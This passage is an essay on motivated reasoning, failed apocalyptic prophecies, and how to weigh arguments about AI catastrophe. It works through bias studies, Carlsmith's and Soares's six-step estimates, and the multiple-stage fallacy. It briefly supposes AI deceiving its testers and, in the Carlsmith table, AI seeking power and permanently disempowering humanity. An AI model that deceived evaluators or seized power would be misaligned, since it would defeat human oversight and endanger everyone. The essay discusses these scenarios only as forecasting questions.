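Psychologists have measured some of the habits that these techniques are supposed to correct. They typically study how people choose evidence by offering a list of article titles and recording which ones people pick. Hart and colleagues combined many such studies in a 2009 meta-analysis and, according to Herd, found an average odds ratio of 1.92 in favour of agreeable material, or nearly two agreeable choices for each disagreeable one.

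Reading both sides does not solve the problem, because people read the two sides differently. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked students to set their feelings aside and rate the strength of political arguments objectively. They timed the students, then had them write down their thoughts. Herd reports that those with the strongest opinions and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to attack them. Per argument, these students had about half a thought supporting the other side, about half a thought criticising their own, and six or more criticising the arguments they disliked. The bias in their ratings was 30 to 40%. Students with weaker opinions and less knowledge were more even-handed, but still had about three times as many thoughts supporting their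 own side.

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a more specific instruction than telling people to be objective. They gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. They gave one group no special instructions and told another to be as unbiased as possible. Students in both groups thought better of the study that agreed with them and came away with more extreme opinions. The researchers told a third group to ask at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had found the opposite, and that group did not show the bias.

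When Ana reads that a model deceived its testers, she can take a minute or two to ask whether she would have found the method convincing if it had shown the model to be honest. Ben can ask the same kind of question about a result that shows no deception. Unlike a crisis of faith, the question applies to one judgement, and they can answer it before deciding what they think about AI as a whole.

Later research is less discouraging than the death penalty study. People rarely become surer of a belief after reading evidence against it. Herd cites work by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019), in which this "backfire effect" appeared for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq but not for other topics, even quite similar ones. People underrate unwelcome evidence, but they usually still move a little in the right direction.

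### When bias and honest reasoning look the same

These results don't necessarily all show bias. Someone with good reason to think that the death penalty deters murder also has good reason to suspect a study that finds the opposite. They would rate the study lower even if they had no wish to be right.

The political scientist Andrew Little proved that for anyone whose wishes distort their beliefs, there is a possible person with no such wishes, the "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", who would believe exactly the same things after any evidence. This result is central to *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025) and comes from his earlier paper, *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*.

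Suppose the evidence Ana has seen justifies a credence of 20% in disaster, which is odds of 1 to 4, but her wish to be right multiplies those odds by 4 and brings her to 50%. Carla has no stake in the matter and started at 50% because of what she had read. A bad test result with a likelihood ratio of 3 takes both of them to 75%. A clean result with a ratio of one half would have taken them to 33%. Since the order of multiplication does not matter, Ana's wish has the same effect as a different starting point, and nobody could tell the two women apart by how their credences respond to any series of test results.

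So Ben cannot prove that Ana is biased by pointing out that clean test results barely change her mind, because she may honestly think the tests miss most deception. But Ana cannot rule out bias by showing that a reasonable person could have reached her conclusion, because a biased person could have reached it too.

Newer experiments try to avoid this problem by controlling what people know or what they want. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked people factual questions and had them give guesses that they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. He then gave them a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their guess, from a source that might or might not be truthful. Since people considered both equally likely, the message gave them no reason to trust the source more or less. They still put more trust in sources that told them what they wanted to hear.

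Other researchers have randomly assigned people a motive. In one study that Herd describes, Erica Dawson and colleagues (2002) asked people to test a rule. About half looked for evidence that could disprove it when it implied that they might die early, compared with about 15% when it didn't. People can apparently search for counterevidence, and do so much more often when they want to find it.

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) tests for motivated reasoning using the fact that honest updating gives the same result whatever order the evidence comes in. The study showed 1,500 Americans real ballot proposals. Each participant learned which party's politicians supported a proposal and read a reason for or against it. If party loyalty distorts how people read the reason, the endorsement should matter more when they see it first.

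Participants were about 12 percentage points more willing to vote for a proposal when their own party supported it than when the other party did. Seeing the endorsement first did not increase this effect, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than about one point. Participants also rated reasons that matched their existing opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Earlier researchers often took that pattern as a sign of motivated reasoning, but here it appeared even though the order made no difference.

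In a second experiment, also with 1,500 people, Little and Nunnari told participants to argue for or against a proposal, with a possible bonus for being persuasive. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposal, and others afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people arguing in favour ended up 7.1 points more supportive than people arguing against. Learning it beforehand widened that gap by another 4.7 points. Both groups could see the same kinds of information, so knowing their side in advance probably changed how people read it. Little and Nunnari acknowledge that order can matter for other reasons, such as how memory works, and their own memory tests found no clear difference.

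This is a problem for Ana and Ben, who argue for a living and have known for years which side they are on. Little and Nunnari suggest that activists and politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. Nobody knows how much larger the effect would be after ten years in a job than after writing one short essay for a small bonus.

Their method also misses bias when a wish changes only a person's starting point, as in Ana's case above, because the wish then has the same effect whatever order the evidence comes in. Little and Nunnari find this less worrying in the long run, because enough evidence will eventually lead people with different starting points to agree. But for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction, that evidence may come too late to be useful.

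### How far small biases might add up

Most of the measured effects are modest. Herd argues that they still matter a lot, because people form opinions about AI in several stages and can be biased at each one. He multiplies the odds of the favoured conclusion by a number for each bias, and counts every stage twice, once for the person's own bias and once for the bias of the people they trust.

| Stage | Very careful debiaser | Typical thinker | Where the typical figure comes from |
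|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.05 | 1.25 | Guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | 1.9 | Hart and colleagues |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.06 | 1.12 | Studies of political bias, roughly converted |
| Remembering evidence | 1.02 | 1.1 | Recall studies with mixed results |
| Framing, through others | 1.05 | 1.25 | Guess |
| Selection, through others | 1.1 | 2 | Guess |
| Evaluation, through others | 1.06 | 1.12 | Guess, after some reading on trust in sources |
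| Memory, through others | 1.02 | 1.1 | Guess |
| Product | 1.55 | 9.01 | |
| After adjustment | 1.39 | 6.60 | The adjustment is a guess |

The adjustment allows for biases that do not all push the same way. Herd describes it as multiplying the product by 0.7, but his figures fit a different formula, which keeps 70% of the amount by which the product exceeds 1:

1 + 0.7 × (9.01 − 1) ≈ 6.6

If the evidence justifies a credence of 50%, the typical thinker ends up with odds of 6.6 to 1, or about 87% (Herd's table lists 86%). The very careful debiaser ends up at 58%.

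Only three of the eight typical figures come fairly directly from experiments, and they multiply to 2.3, which would turn 50% into 70%. Herd calls the figures for framing a wild guess, but he has a good example of why framing might matter. Carlsmith got his 5% estimate by listing six things that must all happen for AI to cause a disaster and multiplying their probabilities. Soares lists conditions that must all hold for people to avoid a disaster, and his estimate is over 90%. Each list makes its author's conclusion look like the natural one. But the two men may have chosen their lists because of what they already believed, in which case the framing would not be a separate source of bias.

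The figures for the very careful debiaser are guesses too. Herd says they are about a third of the typical effects, but the entries range from about a tenth to a half.

Even the measured figures do not support the way the table uses them. Hart and colleagues found that people choose nearly twice as many articles they agree with as articles they disagree with, and Herd treats this as nearly doubling the odds. But the change in the odds depends on how many articles people read and how persuasive the articles are. Suppose someone reads 20 articles on their own side and 10 on the other. The imbalance multiplies the odds by 1.2 if each article shifts them by 2%, and by 6.2 if each shifts them by 20%.

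Multiplying the biases together can overstate their combined effect, because someone who reads less evidence has less to misjudge. Suppose there are ten equally good pieces of evidence on each side, and each should shift the odds by a factor of 1.2. Someone who reads all ten on their own side but only five on the other multiplies the odds by 2.5. Someone who reads all twenty but tilts each one by 2% in their own favour multiplies the odds by 1.5. The product of the two is 3.7, but a person with both biases reads and tilts only fifteen pieces, so the true figure is 3.3. Evaluation and memory also overlap in the experiments. Taber and Lodge's students drew on remembered counterarguments when they rated arguments, so a table with separate rows for evaluation and memory may count some of the same bias twice.

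Multiplying could also give too low a figure. Herd applies the 12% bias in evaluating evidence only once. If it applied to each of twenty independent pieces of evidence, it would multiply the odds by 9.6, more than his total for all eight biases.

Some people may not combine evidence this way. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes people who weigh several models of the world against each other from people who adopt whichever model fits best. For someone who adopts a single model, a small bias could make no difference when one model fits much better than the rest, but a very large difference when two fit almost equally well.

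The adjustment for correlation has little theoretical basis. Odds combine by multiplication, so it would be more natural to shrink each bias's effect before multiplying. Shrinking each effect to 70% of its size on a logarithmic scale gives 4.7 instead of 6.6, and a credence of 82%.

As a rough check, Herd points to American politics, where one poll found a gap of 57 percentage points between Republicans and Democrats on whether the 2020 election was stolen. That gap cannot show that biases multiply, because people who start with different beliefs and get their news from different sources could end up just as far apart without any motivated reasoning, as Little's proof implies.

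Herd presents his numbers as a rough aid to thought and invites readers to replace them. His totals are all less secure than his qualitative claim that several small errors in the same direction can add up to a large one, and that choosing what to read probably matters most. In another of his columns, for people who select evidence carefully but have most of the other usual biases, a justified 50% becomes about 70%.

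Ana can't just use the table to correct her own beliefs, because the correction depends on how careful a thinker she is. If she is 87% sure of disaster and thinks she is a typical thinker, she will divide her odds by 6.6 and end up at 50%. If she is in fact a very careful debiaser, the right answer is 83%. Ben has the same problem in the other direction. Herd does not count himself among the very careful, and doubts that his readers should either.

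## Why a belief in coming catastrophe deserves suspicion

Someone who can't measure their own bias can still check how beliefs like theirs have usually turned out, and the record for predictions of catastrophe is discouraging. Charles Taze Russell, who founded the movement that became the Jehovah's Witnesses, gave 1874 as the date of the end. According to Conway Hall, a London humanist charity, the movement later named 1914, 1925, 1941 and 1975. The Catholic Apostolic Church expected Christ to return between 1838 and 1855, and died out because it had no way of appointing clergy after that.

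### The comparison with prophecy

In *The AI messiah*, a post on the EA Forum, Briggs (2022) imagines a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. The man says that people will all die or live in hell on earth unless they are ready, in which case they will live in heaven on earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. Briggs thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have the same form. He gives such arguments almost no weight, because people have made many such claims and all have been wrong so far. Agreement among experts inside the community would not move him much either, since trusting the believers in the earlier cases would have misled people.

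*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, uses the work of Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, to develop the parallel between religious apocalypse and predictions about AI. Early Jewish and Christian writers expected God to end history and give people glorified bodies in a new world, while some writers on AI expect people to upload their minds into machines and live in a virtual paradise. The parallel fits people who hope for paradise better than people who expect extinction, so anyone who distrusts pessimists because of the parallel should also distrust a company that promises abundance.

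The essay proposes that anyone who predicts the end of the world should explain how their prediction differs from the failed ones and why that difference makes it credible. Climate scientists pass this test, because one review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 found that all of them correctly projected warming and 10 matched the observed rate. The essay says AI researchers fail it because of their history of broken promises, such as a Japanese project that cost $850 million and ended in disappointment in 1992. That history is weaker evidence now that AI can do much of what researchers once promised too early. But building capable machines does not test the further prediction that they will kill everyone.

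One reader answered Briggs with a different reference class, or set of similar past cases. In 1942 a physicist could have warned that atomic weapons were coming and might end humanity. In January 2020 a doctor could have warned that a new disease would kill millions unless the authorities locked down a province. In 1519 an Aztec scout could have reported strangers in giant boats, and an official who dismissed this as one more religious scare would have been badly wrong. Briggs replied that he meant only claims that a godlike being will soon bring either heaven or ruin. The reader pointed out that believers know what their messiah wants, whereas the worry about AI is that nobody will know what it wants.

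The reader chose these three cases because the danger was real, so they are filtered evidence. A fair list would also include the outbreaks that died out and the invasions that never came. The warning about atomic weapons was only half right, since the bomb arrived within three years but extinction has not followed. Still, a fair list of warnings about weapons, diseases and invaders would contain many real disasters, while a list of religious prophecies that named a date contains none. Which list a person thinks warnings about AI belong on therefore heavily affects how low a starting credence the comparison justifies.

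### How far survival biases the record

Nobody would be alive after human extinction to look back on it, so every generation that checks the record will find that all predictions of extinction have failed, however dangerous the world has been.

The failure of every past prediction of extinction is no evidence that such predictions never come true, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to read the record. Suppose that either these predictions never come true or each has a 10% chance of doing so. After 20 predictions, the probability that all have failed is 100% on the first hypothesis and about 12% on the second, so ordinary updating would multiply the odds of the first by about 8. But among people who are alive to read the record, the probability that all have failed is 100% on either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio for them is therefore 1, and their odds should stay the same.

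Philosophers disagree about whether this second calculation is right. In an example from John Leslie, a man faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. He could not have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably conclude that they meant to miss. If the same reasoning applies to humanity, its survival is evidence of safety.

Even on the view that is worst for Briggs, much of the record still counts as evidence, because most of the famous prophecies did not predict that everyone would die, and survivors could have seen them come true. In 1920 the Jehovah's Witnesses had the slogan "Millions now living will never die!" *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) describes a Baha'i sect whose members entered fallout shelters on April 29, 1980, expecting a nuclear war to kill a third of the world's population in its first hour.

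A rule of thumb that goes back to the mathematician Laplace gives a rough idea of the difference. If something has failed to happen in n attempts, the rule puts its chance on the next attempt at 1 in n + 2. Suppose historians had collected 200 failed predictions of the end, and 150 of the predicted disasters would have left witnesses. These numbers are invented, but they show the size of the correction:

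| Predictions counted | Number | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 200 | 0.5% |
| Only those that would have left witnesses | 150 | 0.7% |
| Independent sources among those 150 | 20 | 4.5% |

Removing the predictions of total extinction barely changes the result, but the last row matters more. The Jehovah's Witnesses drew all their dates from the Bible, so their five failed predictions are weaker evidence than five unrelated ones would be. The reader who answered Briggs suspected that Christianity had also inspired many of the other messianic stories.

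Lengthening the record also makes it less relevant. The failed prophecies that would have left witnesses had they come true mostly relied on scripture or visions, so they are poor matches for an argument about machines. Warnings that a new technology will kill everyone are closer matches, but there are few of them, and nobody would be left to record one that came true. The record therefore justifies starting with a low credence, perhaps a few per cent, in a claim supported only by the story. Further evidence can raise that credence considerably. If the evidence is ten times more probable when the danger is real than when it is not, it raises 4.5% to about 32%. Briggs accepts that other people may have detailed arguments that outweigh the record.

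### The prophecy that failed in 1954

Critics sometimes add that believers will not learn from a missed date, because failure strengthens their faith. The classic source for this claim is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said extraterrestrials sent her messages. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first.

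No saucers came. Early that morning, Martin announced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now called the newspapers and looked for converts. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. The members had given up too much to admit a mistake, so they reassured themselves by persuading others.

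Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, went through Festinger's newly unsealed papers and disputes almost all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025). He shows that the group was looking for converts well before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor who was one of Martin's two most important followers, published the prophecy in a magazine that September and announced a book of her teachings. Riecken described "a great deal of proselytizing" in his own notes from December 18.

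Kelly also found that the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She channelled messages for the rest of her life, and later followers compiled her teachings into 24 volumes, but these neither defend the prophecy nor promote the message that replaced it.

The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain why and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and could not let himself doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of Festinger's theory. Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message saying that God had spared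 the world only after Riecken's announcement.

Some of Kelly's conclusions go further than his evidence. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, who thinks Kelly focuses too much on recruitment and overlooks how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. They seem to have dropped the prediction but kept the outlook that produced it. A commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on LessWrong, saw little support for Kelly's charge that the psychologists knew their claims were false. The commenter also noted that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues fit their own theory better than Martin's group did, because the psychologists' prediction failed and they then sought converts to it. The discussion had practical relevance for LessWrong because one of Yudkowsky's essays on group belief uses *When Prophecy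 Fails* as a source.

Other researchers looked for the same effect in other groups and generally did not find it. Two influential reviews, by Gordon Melton in 1985 and Lorne Dawson in 1999, nevertheless concluded that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that scholars can find surviving groups more easily than defunct ones, and that even in the published cases the most common outcome is the end of the group. Groups do better if they base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on a leader's visions.

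So there is little reason to expect that a failed forecast about AI would make LessWrong more fervent. A more plausible problem is that its members could keep revising their dates without ever admitting that a forecast had failed. *How Prophecy Succeeds*, a study of the Jehovah's Witnesses, attributes their changes of date more to revised readings of biblical chronology than to failed predictions. Scientific arguments also have a widely accepted authority behind them, and people who use them could change their dates in a similar way. Honest forecasters revise dates too, so it is hard to tell them from people who won't admit a failure.

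Valentine, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches rationality workshops, raised this worry in the 2025 post *Consider chilling out in 2028*. A friend had compared talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine proposed that the community seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 felt basically the same as when he wrote the post. The first commenter objected that most people they knew who expected advanced AI fairly soon thought it would most likely arrive between 2032 and 2037, so reaching 2028 safely would prove little.

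The reply is mostly right. Suppose someone is 50% sure that AI will cause a disaster, and thinks that if it does, there is a 10% chance the disaster will happen before 2028. If it hasn't happened by then, their credence should fall to about 47%. But they do have to make that small reduction, and lower their credence again as each later date passes without a disaster. *Varieties of Doom* suggests one reason people may not lower it. "Doom" covers many different outcomes, and people who stop believing in one may move their anxiety to another.

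### What the belief does for the believer

A belief can also last because of what it gives people. Briggs points out that effective altruists pledge part of their income, often follow special diets, gather at conferences and study texts by a recognised elite. A commenter on his post thought that most early converts to AI safety had weighed the arguments, but that as the cause grew, others would join out of conformity, for money or because leaders endorsed it. Plenty of worthwhile causes offer the same rewards, but the rewards are a problem here because a member who stopped expecting catastrophe might lose friends, a job and a sense of doing the most important work in the world.

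Some members have described how this affected them. Valentine writes in his LessWrong profile that by 2012 he had been trying to save the world for about a decade. In 2020 he realised that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In his essay *Here's the exit* (2022), he argued that many LessWrong readers were doing the same. In the discussion that followed, he explained how he thinks this happens. A person who has some inner pain, and a habit of distracting themselves from it, can't escape the pain and so projects it onto the outside world. Whenever they notice the pain, they think it is about AI. Their work on AI then partly serves as a distraction, and they can't tell which part.

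Valentine's 2025 post adds an account of how alarm grows in a group. Frightened people tell each other how terrible the situation is, which feels a little like being heard but doesn't comfort them, so they raise the alarm further. If someone suggests that the fear has a personal source, they reject the idea because it seems to make a real danger less urgent. Valentine accepts that the danger may be real, but he argues that a frightened person may describe it in whatever way gets the strongest response.

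Anna Salamon, another founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, wrote about the strain in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020). Over 12 years she had talked with a few hundred people who were starting to take the arrival of superintelligence seriously. She guessed that this change was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some stopped believing that they should have free time or enough sleep. Some could no longer relax at the beach with friends, or buy a hot cocoa without wondering whether the money should go to something more important. People in this state are probably worse at noticing their own mistakes, especially if they have lost touch with friends who don't share their fears.

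Salamon's account also counts against the simplest version of the charge, that people believe in catastrophe because they enjoy it. Valentine could reply that addictions make people miserable too. But his theory is difficult to test, and he admits that it may be hard to prove him wrong if he is. If a member's objections to the theory count as further symptoms, it has the same fault as the reasoning of the witch-hunters Spee described.

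All this evidence comes from people describing themselves and their friends, so it can't show how common the problem is. Several readers of *Here's the exit* said it described them well. Others said it was nothing like their experience, and at least one of them still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a member describes finding Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but not feeling that the danger was real until an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Fear is unlikely to explain why the arguments convinced this member, because the fear came later.

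Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed with Valentine that decisions driven by deep fear often do harm, but he rejected the idea that people must see through their fear before they can do anything useful. He expects that people who were still coming to terms with their emotions did almost all the good and important work in history.

### Why people also neglect catastrophe

People also have motives to dismiss a catastrophe, and some ordinary habits of thought have the same effect. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky, describes many of these habits. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall a human extinction. Research on flood plains found that people treat the worst flood they have experienced as the worst that can happen. Dams stop the small floods, so people take fewer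 precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up.

People also respond weakly to the scale of a harm. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If concern grows this slowly, a disaster that kills everyone may not seem much worse than one that kills a million people.

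Other people's calm makes inaction easier. In experiments in the 1960s, smoke came under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those waiting alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those waiting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky applies this to a question he often heard, which was why, if the danger was real, so few people were doing anything about it. The people asking may also be judging the danger by how others react.

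He adds that the thought of extinction is so unpleasant that people may search harder for arguments that it won't happen than for arguments that it will. Someone like Ben, the invented head of research who calls the danger exaggerated, also has a salary and shares to protect.

The chapter also describes biases that can make people overestimate the risk of catastrophe. People overestimate rare and dramatic causes of death, and their errors closely follow what newspapers report. They also find a story more believable when it contains more detail, although every added detail makes it less probable. One group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. The same mistake makes people too ready to believe a vivid account of how AI would kill everyone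 or a detailed plan for keeping AI safe.

Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, but by 2008 he regarded his own forecast as "complete gibberish".

Counting the biases on each side would not show which side is right, because nobody knows how strongly each bias affects judgements about extinction. In 2008 Yudkowsky noted that there were no experiments on that subject yet. The smoke experiment explains why people might ignore a real fire, but they could ignore a false alarm for the same reason.

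### What suspicion can do

Yudkowsky ends the chapter by warning that every true idea that makes a person uncomfortable will seem to match at least one known psychological error. His logic is right, though the warning is convenient for someone defending an alarming forecast. If almost any uncomfortable idea, true or false, can be matched to some bias, a match is very weak evidence that the idea is false. The resemblance to failed prophecy is stronger evidence, because those predictions were tested and failed.

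Yudkowsky's example is a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A critic might say the novel shows that its author can't cope with modern technology. That could be a fair comment on the novel, but estimating the chance of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy. He advises people who suspect a psychological error to find the factual errors first. Accusations of bias are most useful when they point to a particular step in the reasoning. Someone who says that a forecast gains false plausibility from its details, for example, can list the details and ask how likely each one is.

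Suspicion can help Ana, the invented researcher who expects disaster, decide what to check. She avoids asking whether ordinary engineering will solve the problem, and her sense of purpose is one more reason to ask. If she became more worried after a weekend with equally worried friends, she can ask whether any of them told her something new. She may find, on checking, that an argument she accepted too quickly is sound.

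It can also help other people judge how much weight to give her opinion. Suppose an outsider gives disaster a 10% chance, then raises that to 25% because Ana, whom they consider a careful expert, is alarmed. The outsider then learns that her job, her friends and her fears would make her alarmed whether or not the danger was real. Her alarm no longer counts as evidence, so the outsider should go back to 10%. To go any lower, they would need to find a flaw in her argument or separate evidence that AI is safe.

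## Allowing for errors in the argument itself

Someone who has discounted an advocate's alarm still has to judge her argument, which may contain a mistake that neither she nor her readers have noticed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula that allows for such mistakes.

### A correction for mistakes nobody has found

Suppose Maya, a schoolteacher, reads her first book about AI catastrophe. She can't find anything wrong with it, and if its argument is sound, disaster is 95% likely. But 95% should not be her credence, because the argument may be unsound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound:

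P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

Maya gives the argument a 60% chance of being sound. If it fails, she puts the chance of disaster at 5%, not much more than the record of failed prophecies would justify. Her credence in disaster should then be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 59%.

Both of the numbers she supplied are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Chance the argument is sound | Result if disaster is 5% likely without it | Result if disaster is 30% likely without it |
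|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 89% |
| 60% | 59% | 69% |
| 30% | 32% | 50% |

The right-hand column is for someone who has other reasons to worry. Finding a flaw in one argument for disaster does not show that AI is safe, just as a bad proof of a theorem does not show that the theorem is false.

Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with arguments that reassure people. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is wrong, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the true figure is just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than the report's. One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a serious error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading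 journals, and studies suggesting that hospitals get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

"Probing the Improbable" suggests looking for errors separately in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. For Maya, the theory might be that capable agents tend to seek power, and the model might be that current training methods will produce such agents. If she gives the theory an 80% chance of being adequate, the model an 80% chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations a 95% chance of being correct, the whole argument has a 61% chance of being sound. These numbers are still guesses, but she can now see that she doubts the theory and the model more than the calculations.

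Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes a similar point in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Programmers make serious mistakes far more often than once in a billion tries, so he would be much less confident of a win than the model's figure implies.

Without the model, Alexander would put the incumbent's chance at about 50%. He argues that only strong evidence can justify moving far from there, and that any weakness in the evidence should bring him part of the way back. This is his answer to the possible objection that a mistake could just as easily have made the model's figure too low. In a lottery with a billion players, by contrast, each player's chance is one in a billion before anyone makes a clever argument, and a mistake about how the lottery works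 is as likely to hurt a given player as to help.

Some commenters on LessWrong put the chance that a particle collider would destroy the world as low as one in 10^25, because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions countless times without destroying it. Physicists who studied the collider's safety found a possible gap in this argument, since a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth while one made in a collider might stay. They closed the gap with a separate argument based on white dwarf stars. Alexander points out that someone who is 99% sure an argument is sound can use it to lower their estimate of a risk by a factor of about 100 at most.

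This also applies to reassuring arguments about AI. If Ben, the invented head of research, argues that the risk is one in a thousand, Maya might be 90% sure that he is right and put the risk at 10% if he is wrong. Her overall estimate should then be about 1.1%, which is about eleven times his estimate.

Nobody can remove this doubt completely, because the estimate of how much to trust an argument could also be wrong. But Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces it. If Maya gave each of two such arguments a 60% chance of being sound, there would be a 16% chance that both were flawed. Arguments for AI catastrophe are rarely this independent, because many assume that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own. She should also check whether an author has already allowed for error, so that she doesn't count the same doubt twice.

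### Six steps to disaster

The formula treats an argument's answer as given, but authors can get very different answers by arranging similar considerations differently. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reached his 5% estimate by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. Soares responded with numbers of his own in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

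| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
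| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% |
| This destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares's total is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and their different estimates for the third and fifth steps together account for a factor of more than 5. On the fifth step, Carlsmith thinks that a trillion-dollar disaster might shock governments into acting in time. Soares doubts that an AI able to do that much damage would often stop short of killing everyone. He also doubts that governments would learn from a warning, since they did not stop risky research on viruses after Covid.

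Carlsmith had little confidence in his total. Using low and high guesses for each step, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written in late 2025, he put the probability that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits.

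Soares suspects that the number of steps largely determined the original 5%. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability somewhere near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.5% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. His own answer also changed with the number of steps, from 69% to 77% when he used a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument.

Carlsmith got about 5% from both versions, which seems to count against Soares's suspicion. But he had tried to keep his numbers consistent, and he admits he had got used to thinking in six steps. A better test would be to give each version to a different group of people who had seen neither.

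### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities does protect people from the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. As Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* explains, it can't be more likely that today is a sunny Saturday than that today is a Saturday. The professional forecasters asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland made this mistake. A story about AI that needs ten details to be true, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only a 35% chance of being true in full.

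Yudkowsky had warned about that error, but he also thinks that multiplying long chains of probabilities can mislead people in the opposite direction. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, described in the wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%, and Trump won the nomination.

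Silver's forecast probably went wrong because he did not fully account for what the early stages would reveal. A candidate who wins four difficult contests is probably stronger than people thought, so he is more likely to win the fifth. Yudkowsky, quoted by Kaufman (2016) in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, says that people find it hard to allow for this even when they know they should, because imagining a surprising victory changes their minds less than seeing one. He adds that they often overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, and that anyone who wants the outcome to look unlikely can list more stages.

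Yudkowsky concludes that people should not reason this way at all, which is too strong. One election can't show that a method is bad, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Even the wiki entry says Silver's low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem. A commenter on *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* says the actual errors are treating optional stages as necessary and not properly imagining what one would believe if the earlier stages had happened.

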